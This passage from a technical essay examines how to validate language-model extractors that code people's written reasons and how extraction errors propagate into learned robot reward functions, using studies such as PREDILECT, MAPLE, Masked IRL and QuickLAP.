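The sunscreen study by Pandey and Jajoo coded written reasons with a more elaborate process. Ninety-four Indian women each rated three sunscreen concepts and explained their ratings, which produced 282 answers. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, first coded the reasons for and against buying in each answer.

The model could use the product description only to work out what words referred to. It was instructed not to mark a reason just because the product had that attribute. It couldn't see the ratings.

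Pandey and Jajoo then selected the answers that the small model was most likely to have misread:

- answers for which it had found no reason, or many
- answers on which a simpler method, based on word and sentence vectors, disagreed with it
- answers that had triggered a warning
- known hard cases, such as people who rejected the most expensive sunscreen because of its price

GPT-5.5, a larger model, recoded these answers, and its codes replaced the original ones.

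This probably improved the codes at little cost, but Pandey and Jajoo report no human check of the result. If the small model added one plausible reason to an ordinary answer, the pipeline would not have sent that answer to the larger model. Anyone checking such a pipeline should therefore read a random sample of the answers that never reached the larger model, as well as some that it recoded.

The evidence for the codes is indirect. It comes from predicting how much each woman wanted to buy each product, on a scale from 1 to 5. Predictions from her background and the product description had an average error of 0.863. Adding the coded reasons reduced the error to 0.625, and shuffling the codes between answers raised it to 1.001, so the codes contained information specific to each woman and product.

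However, counting the positive and negative points in each answer, without recording what they were about, reduced the error to 0.593. A model that confused price with texture but got every sign right could therefore have done as well on this test. The improved prediction is decent evidence that the pipeline read the sentiment correctly, but weak evidence that it found the right features. Anyone who validates an extractor by showing that its output improves a prediction should also check how much these counts alone improve it.

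Pandey and Jajoo handled clustering well. They kept each woman's three answers together when splitting the data for training and testing, and they resampled whole respondents to calculate their intervals.

### Tuning texts, repeated runs and new versions

Designers usually improve a prompt by reading its mistakes and revising it. They can't use the same texts for the final score, because the prompt has been fitted to them. Suppose a designer tries ten prompts on 35 texts, each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The best of the ten will score about 94% on average, by luck. Real prompts tend to fail on the same texts, so the inflation would be smaller, but the designer still needs fresh texts to measure it.

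The answers should be split by writer, as in the sunscreen study, so that no one's habits of expression appear on both sides. The codebook should also be developed from answers on only one side. Park and colleagues developed their codes from the same answers they later coded, as did Pandey and Jajoo. This is normal when the aim is to describe those answers, but it doesn't test how well the codes fit new ones.

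The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Schroeder and colleagues prompted each model once per excerpt, which is enough to study how people react to suggestions. To judge an extractor, it's better to run the whole test set about five times and report how much the score varies and how many texts receive different labels in different runs. The score can stay the same even when labels change, if new errors replace old ones. Five runs on the same 35 texts don't narrow the interval for new texts much, because they add no new texts. An extractor can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it adds the goal every time.

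A validation result also applies only to the model version tested. The PREDILECT paper names GPT-4, while Schroeder and colleagues give the exact version, gpt-4-1106-preview, which makes their test easier to repeat. When a provider replaces a model, the evaluator should rerun the test set and compare the outputs text by text. Suppose the new version corrects 12 of 200 texts but mislabels 11 that the old version got right. Accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, but the labels of at least 23 texts have changed, and the new errors may all concern one feature.

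### Features and writers hidden in an average

Checking single features takes more data. With 350 texts, an extractor might report the goal feature only 17 times. If 2 of those reports are wrong, the error rate is 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 3% to 34%. The evaluator can collect extra texts about rare features, as long as their results are kept out of the overall score. PREDILECT's check also has too little data on single features. Holk and colleagues state that GPT-4 misread speed most often, but there were perhaps five disagreements about sentiment and magnitude in total, so that could easily be chance.

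How much people agree about a feature helps to explain a low score on it. In the study of rituals, models did better on the features that people agreed about more (a correlation of 0.61). If people disagree about a feature and the extractor also scores low on it, the feature's definition may be the problem, and a new prompt won't necessarily help.

Overall accuracy can also hide low accuracy for one group of writers. Suppose an extractor correctly reads 270 of 300 texts by native speakers, but only 28 of 40 by people writing in a second language. Its overall accuracy is 88%, but its accuracy for the second group is 70%. Although the confidence interval for that group is wide (55–82%), it lies entirely below the interval for native speakers (86–93%), so the gap is probably real, assuming each person wrote only one text.

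Published samples are often narrow. PREDILECT's participants were crowdworkers aged 22 to 59, and Park and colleagues recruited only people whose first language was English. A robot in a hospital corridor will meet older people, children and people who write very little, so its designers need texts from all three groups.

### A checklist for reading a validation claim

1. **What are the counts?** If a paper gives only percentages, look for the smallest counts that match them and calculate an interval.
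2. **How many people wrote the texts?** Hundreds of texts from 20 people may be worth far fewer independent ones.
3. **Who made the reference labels?** One person, several people and several models provide different evidence, even if the paper calls all of their labels "ground truth".
4. **Had the annotators seen the extractor's answer?** If so, the result is an approval rate, and it probably misses omissions.
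5. **How well did people agree before they discussed the texts?** Agreement after adjudication may mostly reflect one person's decisions.
6. **Were the test texts new?** They should have played no part in writing the prompt, the examples or the codebook.
7. **Could an extractor that names the wrong features pass the test?** Better predictions may need only the right sentiment.
8. **Which model version did the researchers use, and how often did they run it?** A result for an older version is a reason to test the current one, not a substitute for doing so.
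9. **Are there results for each feature and group of writers?** The ones that matter most are the features your reward uses and the people your system will serve.

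## Limiting the effect of extraction errors on the learned reward

Even a well-validated extractor makes mistakes, so a designer also has to decide how far each mistake can move the reward, which depends largely on the learning algorithm. An invented feature that barely affects the reward under one algorithm can dominate it under another.

### Four errors in one update

The regression that Sumers and colleagues used for their shapes game makes the damage easy to calculate. Take two features, distance to people and closeness to the star. At first the estimate for each weight is 0 with a variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. A participant then praises the robot for keeping away from people, which counts as a sentiment of +1. Each feature in the extractor's reading gets a new weight of

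sentiment / (1 + number of features in the reading)

and every other weight stays at 0. The last column shows the straight-line distance from the correct result.

| Reading | Weights (people, star) | Distance from correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.50, 0) | 0 |
| Invented feature: adds the star | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.37 |
| Omission: reports nothing | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Reversed sentiment | (−0.50, 0) | 1.00 |

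The reversed sentiment does the most damage and the invented feature does the least. The reversed sentiment moves the weight as far in the wrong direction as the correct reading would have moved it in the right one. This ranking seems to contradict Holk and colleagues, who worry more about invented features than omissions. They argue that the system can still learn from the person's choice between the two clips after an omission.

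Adding that choice to the calculation doesn't change the order of the three errors. Suppose the preferred clip was one unit better on both features, and we model the choice with the Bradley-Terry formula. The most probable weights are then 0.26 from the correct result after an invented feature, 0.31 after an omission and 0.93 after a reversal. After the omission, both weights are 0.34, because the choice alone gives the star as much credit as the distance to people. The invented feature also gives them equal credit.

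The claim looks more plausible if the clips differed only in distance to people. An omission then leaves the star's weight at 0, while an invented feature raises it to 0.21. So falling back on the choice is safe when it has only one plausible explanation, which is also when a written reason is least needed.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Across many texts, the pattern of errors matters more than the size of any single error. Suppose 90 texts praise the robot's distance from people and 10 praise its slow driving, and the extractor reverses the sentiment in 10 of the 100 texts.

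| Reversed texts | Weight for distance | Weight for slow driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10, spread evenly (9 and 1) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 10, all about slow driving | 0.99 | −0.91 |

Both extractors misread 10% of the texts. The first extractor's errors are spread evenly, which multiplies both weights by 0.8, so the same behaviour still scores highest. The second extractor's errors all concern slow driving, and the robot learns to drive fast. Collecting more data makes this worse, since with ten times as many texts and the same pattern of errors, the weight for slow driving would be −0.99.

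The same applies to features the extractor invents. Suppose ten more texts say only "It was just better". If the extractor adds closeness to the star as a good thing every time, closeness gets a weight of 0.91, as much as slow driving gets without errors, although nobody mentioned it. If the extractor adds closeness as a good thing in five texts and a bad thing in the other five, its weight is 0.

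The regression can also correct for some features that the extractor invents. If the extractor adds the star to 10 of 100 texts that praise distance, the star's weight is only 0.01, because the other 90 texts give distance the same praise without the star. If it adds the star to all 100, the two features always appear together, and each gets a weight of about 0.50. PREDILECT's triples don't allow this correction, because each feature comes with its own sentiment instead of sharing a total with the others.

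Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, show how well a system can cope with random errors. They had language models judge which of two consecutive moments in a simulated task was closer to the goal, and trained a scoring model on the answers. The agent's reward was the change in score from one moment to the next. If the language model ranks the second moment higher in a share c of repeated queries, the scoring model learns a gap of

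ln(c / (1 − c))

The gap is 2.2 if the answers agree 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60% and 0 at 50%. Inconsistent answers therefore produce almost no reward, which is better than producing a wrong reward.

Lin and colleagues tested how much error this method tolerates by adding random mistakes to correct rankings in a game with locked doors. When only 60% of the rankings were correct, the agent learned nothing from one ranking per pair but came close to the best possible result with ten. Querying five times per pair also helped when the rankings came from Mixtral, an open model that often contradicted itself.

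These results are for rankings of game states, with mistakes added independently of each other. But an extractor that adds the goal because of its prompt will probably add it in all ten runs, and the learning algorithm will then treat the goal as certain. Repeated runs are therefore useful mainly for finding unstable readings and giving them less weight.

### PREDILECT's highlights

PREDILECT has no explicit weights to adjust, because its reward function is a neural network. Instead, each triple marks a stretch of the preferred clip as good or bad. Holk and colleagues call these stretches positive and negative *highlights*. They all have the same length, and a program finds them by measuring every feature, such as the distance in metres to the nearest person, at every moment of the clip.

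Training minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = choice loss − α₊ × (reward on positive highlights) + α₋ × (reward on negative highlights)

The choice loss is small when the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the choices people made. The coefficients α₊ and α₋ set how much the highlights count. The signs of the two highlight terms follow Holk and colleagues' stated aim, because the printed signs would do the reverse, as noted earlier. Within a highlight, the last moment counts in full and earlier ones count progressively less. With a discount of 0.9, for example, the last three moments count 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

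A false triple can do lasting harm in this design. The choice loss hardly changes the network once it predicts a choice with confidence, but the highlight terms keep changing it until its output approaches the limit of 1 or −1. The search also finds a stretch even for a false triple, because every feature has a highest and lowest point, however little it varies. If GPT-4 wrongly extracts "distance to goal, positive, low", the program rewards the moment when the robot was closest to the star. The errors accumulate because the program does this for every text from which GPT-4 wrongly extracts that triple.

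Designers can limit the harm by choosing smaller coefficients, and with both at zero the system learns from choices alone. Holk and colleagues don't report their coefficients, the discount or the length of a highlight, so readers can't calculate how strongly one false triple pushed the reward. Designers can also skip highlights for features that hardly vary within the clip, or ignore a feature that the extractor often invents. Holk and colleagues filtered highlights for a different purpose, training a robot using only those about safety. That robot kept applying a strong force to stay away from people, while the robot trained on choices alone gradually reduced it.

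### What PREDILECT's results show about the errors

In simulated tests, a program supplied the choices and the reasons. It got 10% of the choices wrong, but there were no extraction errors because no language model read the reasons. In a running task called Cheetah, choices and highlights from 200 queries led to a final reward of 2,378. Highlights alone led to 635 with 200 queries and 968 with 400. So the highlights helped when added to the choices but were a poor replacement for them.

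The corridor study collected 400 preferences from each group of 20 real people and asked only one group for reasons. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward just above 0.8, while the one trained on choices alone reached about 0.6.

GPT-4's errors evidently didn't cancel out the benefit of asking for reasons, but the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the extraction. The groups were different people, and one group gave extra information. The highlights also depend on the designers' choice of three relevant features, which would help even if GPT-4 read the texts badly. If the reported reward gives credit for reaching the star, an invented goal could even have raised it.

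A better test would be to train the robot several times on the same choices and texts. One version would use GPT-4's triples, and another would use those triples after people had corrected them. The difference in performance between the two would be the effect of the extraction errors. A third version could ignore the texts and attach the same two triples to every choice, favouring distance from people and progress towards the star. If it did as well as the version with GPT-4's triples, the benefit would come from the feature list rather than from reading people's reasons.

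*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) provides some evidence that a bad reading can be worse than none. In its system, a language model reads a person's instructions and explanations and proposes weights for named concepts, such as "avoid walls". The system treats these weights as a first guess and revises them using the person's choices. The table shows results after five rounds of feedback from simulated people. The *cost gap* is how much worse the resulting behaviour is than the best behaviour under the person's true preferences, so lower is better.

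| Source of the weights | Household robot: cost gap | Household robot: choices predicted | Route planning: cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 1.40 | 82% | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 92% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 87% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.90 | 83% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 87% | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.55 | 85% | 0.27 |

Reading the text helped in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, the household robot behaved much worse with GPT-4o-mini than with choices alone, which Mahmud and colleagues attribute to highly misaligned weights for certain instructions. The GPT-4o-mini version still predicted choices slightly more accurately than the baseline, so prediction accuracy did not reveal the bad behaviour.

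The result supports Holk and colleagues' general worry, but the misaligned weights could have come from invented features, reversed directions or exaggerated importance. The figures therefore don't show whether inventing a feature does more harm than omitting one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model may avoid the failure.

### Deleting inputs or discouraging their use

The answer also depends on what the algorithm does with a feature that the extractor leaves out. *Masked IRL*, the study of a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, compares two ways of using a relevance mask. The first sets every "irrelevant" input to zero, so the reward model can't use it at all. The second leaves the inputs in place but penalises the model for being sensitive to them. During training, a program adds a random number between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant input at a time and measures how much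 the predicted reward changes. The loss is then

loss = demonstration loss + λ × (total change in reward from altering irrelevant inputs)

The demonstration loss is small when the model gives high rewards to the movements people demonstrated, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the mask wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, deleting that position means the robot can never learn to avoid the laptop, however many demonstrations it sees. With the penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh the mask if they consistently show the arm going round the laptop. The opposite error, marking the person's position as relevant when it isn't, does less harm with either method. The model then has to learn from the demonstrations whether the person matters, and a coincidence in the data is more likely to mislead it. Omitting a relevant feature is therefore the worse error here, whereas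 Holk and colleagues expect the reverse for PREDILECT.

Hwang and colleagues tested both methods with correct masks and with masks from GPT-4o. They simulated people with up to five preferences each, such as keeping the mug close to the table, and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two movements. With correct masks, both methods beat a baseline that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still matched or beat the baseline. On average, the baseline needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as the penalty method.

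Hwang and colleagues think deletion failed because GPT-4o's masks removed inputs that mattered. This is plausible, but they measured the masks' accuracy only for instructions about a single feature, and when those instructions were clear, the masks had perfect recall. If their explanation is right, the masks probably removed relevant inputs when instructions combined several preferences.

They also tested the rewards on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided the arm by hand. They measured *regret*, the true reward lost by choosing the movement that the learned reward ranks highest instead of the best one available. Compared with the baseline, the penalty reduced regret by 59.4% with oracle masks and by 44.8% with masks from GPT-4o.

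This comparison isolates extraction quality because only the mask changes. With the baseline's regret scaled to 100, regret is 40.6 with correct masks and 55.2 with GPT-4o's masks. The extractor's errors therefore remove about a quarter of the improvement that correct masks give. That figure applies to this robot and these instructions, but researchers could run the same comparison for written reasons.

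### Letting confidence set the size of the change

QuickLAP adjusts the influence of each reading separately. For each reward weight, GPT-4o proposes a shift μ and a confidence. A formula turns the confidence into a *language variance* σ², which is small when the confidence is high. The driver's steering also provides a signal, ΔΦ, the change it caused in the feature.

Three forces determine how far the weight moves. The steering pushes it by ΔΦ. The words pull it towards the proposed shift, more strongly when σ² is small. The system's previous estimate pulls it back towards no change, with a strength Λ called the *prior precision*. If d is the change in the weight, the forces balance when

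ΔΦ − Λd + (μ − d)/σ² = 0

Solving for d gives Abi Nader and colleagues' update rule:

d = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Suppose GPT-4o wrongly proposes a shift of 2 for a feature the driver doesn't care about, and Λ is 1. The last column adds steering that points the other way.

| Language variance | Matching confidence | Change with no physical signal | Change if ΔΦ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 1.82 | 1.77 |
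| 9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.25 |

At low confidence, the wrong shift moves the weight by only a tenth of its size, and a small physical correction is enough to reverse it. At high confidence, the system adopts nearly all of the shift and the steering makes almost no difference. (The matching confidences assume the settings that Abi Nader and colleagues use to illustrate the rule.)

Errors can also accumulate over a drive. In Sumers and colleagues' regression, each message makes the system more certain, so later messages count for less. But QuickLAP's prior precision depends only on the current mask, so earlier interventions don't reduce the effect of later ones. At the lower variance, the same wrong shift in four interventions would move the weight by 7.3, unless GPT-4o proposed smaller shifts in response to the growing weight in its prompt. The same property also lets a driver undo an early mistake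 quickly.

When the mask marks a feature as irrelevant, Λ rises to about one million in the published settings. A shift of 2 at a variance of 0.1 then moves the weight by only 0.00002, so omitting a feature in the first call has nearly the same effect as deleting the input. If GPT-4o returns a confidence of exactly 1, the variance is zero and the system adopts the whole shift, regardless of the steering or the mask. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum variance.

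As another safeguard, the published implementation limits the shift to five times the change the steering made to the feature. With no physical signal, the limit is zero, so the program would discard the wrong shift of 2. If the steering changed the feature by 0.1, the limit would be 0.5.

A designer could also apply this idea to written reasons by limiting each reason's influence according to how much the two clips differ on the feature it mentions. If both robots drove at the same speed, a reported preference about speed would have no effect on the reward, regardless of the extractor's confidence. The limit doesn't help when the extractor reverses the direction of a preference, because it only restricts the size of the change.

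### Checking the confidence

All of this assumes that the model's confidence values are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the readings given a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Abi Nader and colleagues assume reasonable calibration, but call calibrating language models an open challenge. They suggest testing the effect of deliberately altering the confidence values, but don't report doing so. Their good results in the user study are only indirect evidence of calibration, since the steering could have compensated for badly chosen confidences.

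The assumption may be wrong. In Yoon and colleagues' negation tests, greater confidence went with more errors. An extractor that adds the robot's goal to every text may also be very confident about it, because the goal is so plausible. High confidence would then give the most influence to the errors that accumulate.

Calibrated probabilities aren't enough for QuickLAP either, because its rule needs a variance. At a confidence of 0.75, the formula gives a variance of 0.11, and the words get 90% of the influence. Suppose a test shows that shifts with this confidence are right 75% of the time and otherwise off by 2, too high as often as too low. Their average squared error is 0.25 × 2² = 1, so the variance should be 1 and the words should get only 50% of the influence, even though the confidence matched how often the shifts were right.

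This test needs simulated drivers with known weights because people can't label shifts, but human labels are enough for triples and masks. The evaluator groups the extractor's readings by stated confidence, calculates the share that are correct in each group, and uses that share in place of the stated confidence. Each feature needs a separate check if there is enough data, because a confidence of 0.9 could be accurate for speed but far too high for the goal. The extractor's consistency over several runs may work better than its stated confidence, and can be checked the same way.

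### Asking the person to confirm a reading

A system can also ask participants whether it has interpreted their reason correctly, for example, "Did you prefer this clip because the robot was closer to the star?" The usefulness of this check depends on how often people reject a wrong interpretation.

Suppose 90% of the extractor's readings are correct and people confirm all of those. If they reject 70% of the false ones, 97% of the confirmed readings are correct. If they reject only 9%, the rate at which Wu's participants objected to a false statement about their own choice, just 91% are correct. Wu's test was unusually misleading, so people would probably reject more of the false readings here. Still, a "no" is more informative than a "yes", and the system shouldn't treat a confirmed reading as certain.

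A second pair of clips can test the extractor's interpretation of a participant's reason without suggesting an answer. If the extractor's output indicates that the participant cares about the star, the system shows two clips that differ only in how close the robot gets to it. A participant who has no preference between them probably doesn't care much about the star. The test checks what the participant wants rather than what their sentence meant, because the reward depends on what they want.

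MAPLE similarly asks about the pairs on which its current candidate rewards disagree most, since the answer will rule out the largest number of them. People often find these pairs hard to compare. In the route-planning simulation, people could answer about 64% of random questions but only 43% of those selected this way. When a language model first screened the questions using people's earlier comments about difficulty, such as "they are very similar in terms of safety", the share rose to 58%. The people were simulated, so it is unknown how much screening would help real participants.

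Asking about every reading would also be tiresome, so it makes sense to ask only when the reading is uncertain and would change the robot's behaviour. For recurring errors, it may be better to ask at the end of the session, when the system can show the participant the reward it has learned. MAPLE makes this possible because its reward is a weighted sum of named concepts, which Mahmud and colleagues intend people to inspect. A statement such as "You care about the star almost as much as about your own space" summarises twenty readings at once, and a person who never mentioned the star has a good chance of noticing the mistake. PREDILECT's neural network has no such list of weights, so the system would have to show example behaviour instead.

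### Correcting totals for a group

Sometimes a designer only needs to know how common a reason is, for instance to decide whether reaching the star should be part of everyone's default reward. Statistical corrections can help estimate this, even if the language model misreads many individual explanations.

Suppose an extractor reports the goal in 500 of 2,000 texts, or 25%. Annotators label a separate random sample of 400 texts from the same study. In this sample, 80 texts give the goal as a reason and the extractor finds 72 of them, a recall of 90%. It also reports the goal in 32 of the other 320, a false alarm rate of 10%. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such cases in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

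true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

The corrected share is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 18.75%, or 375 texts instead of 500. The formula assumes that the error rates are the same in the sample and in the full set. It becomes unstable when recall is close to the false alarm rate, because it then divides by a number near zero.

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, corrects the total more directly. It takes the extractor's share in the large set, 25%, and adds the annotators' share minus the extractor's share in the labelled sample. Annotators found the goal in 20% of the sample and the extractor reported it in 26%, so the corrected share is 25% + (20% − 26%) = 19%, with a 95% interval from 15.4% to 22.6%. The 400 human labels alone would give 20%, with an interval from 16.1% to 23.9%. The extractor's 2,000 readings add little precision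 because it makes too many mistakes on this feature.

Neither method corrects individual readings. By the first estimate, about 163 of the 500 reported goals are false and about 37 real ones are missing, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. A designer could count each reported goal as 0.68 of a reason, since about 68% of them are real. This would give the goal roughly the right total influence on a shared reward, but it doesn't work for a robot that adapts to one person. When the model reports the star as that person's goal, the robot would give it some weight even if they never mentioned it, and only about two-thirds of the proper weight if they did.
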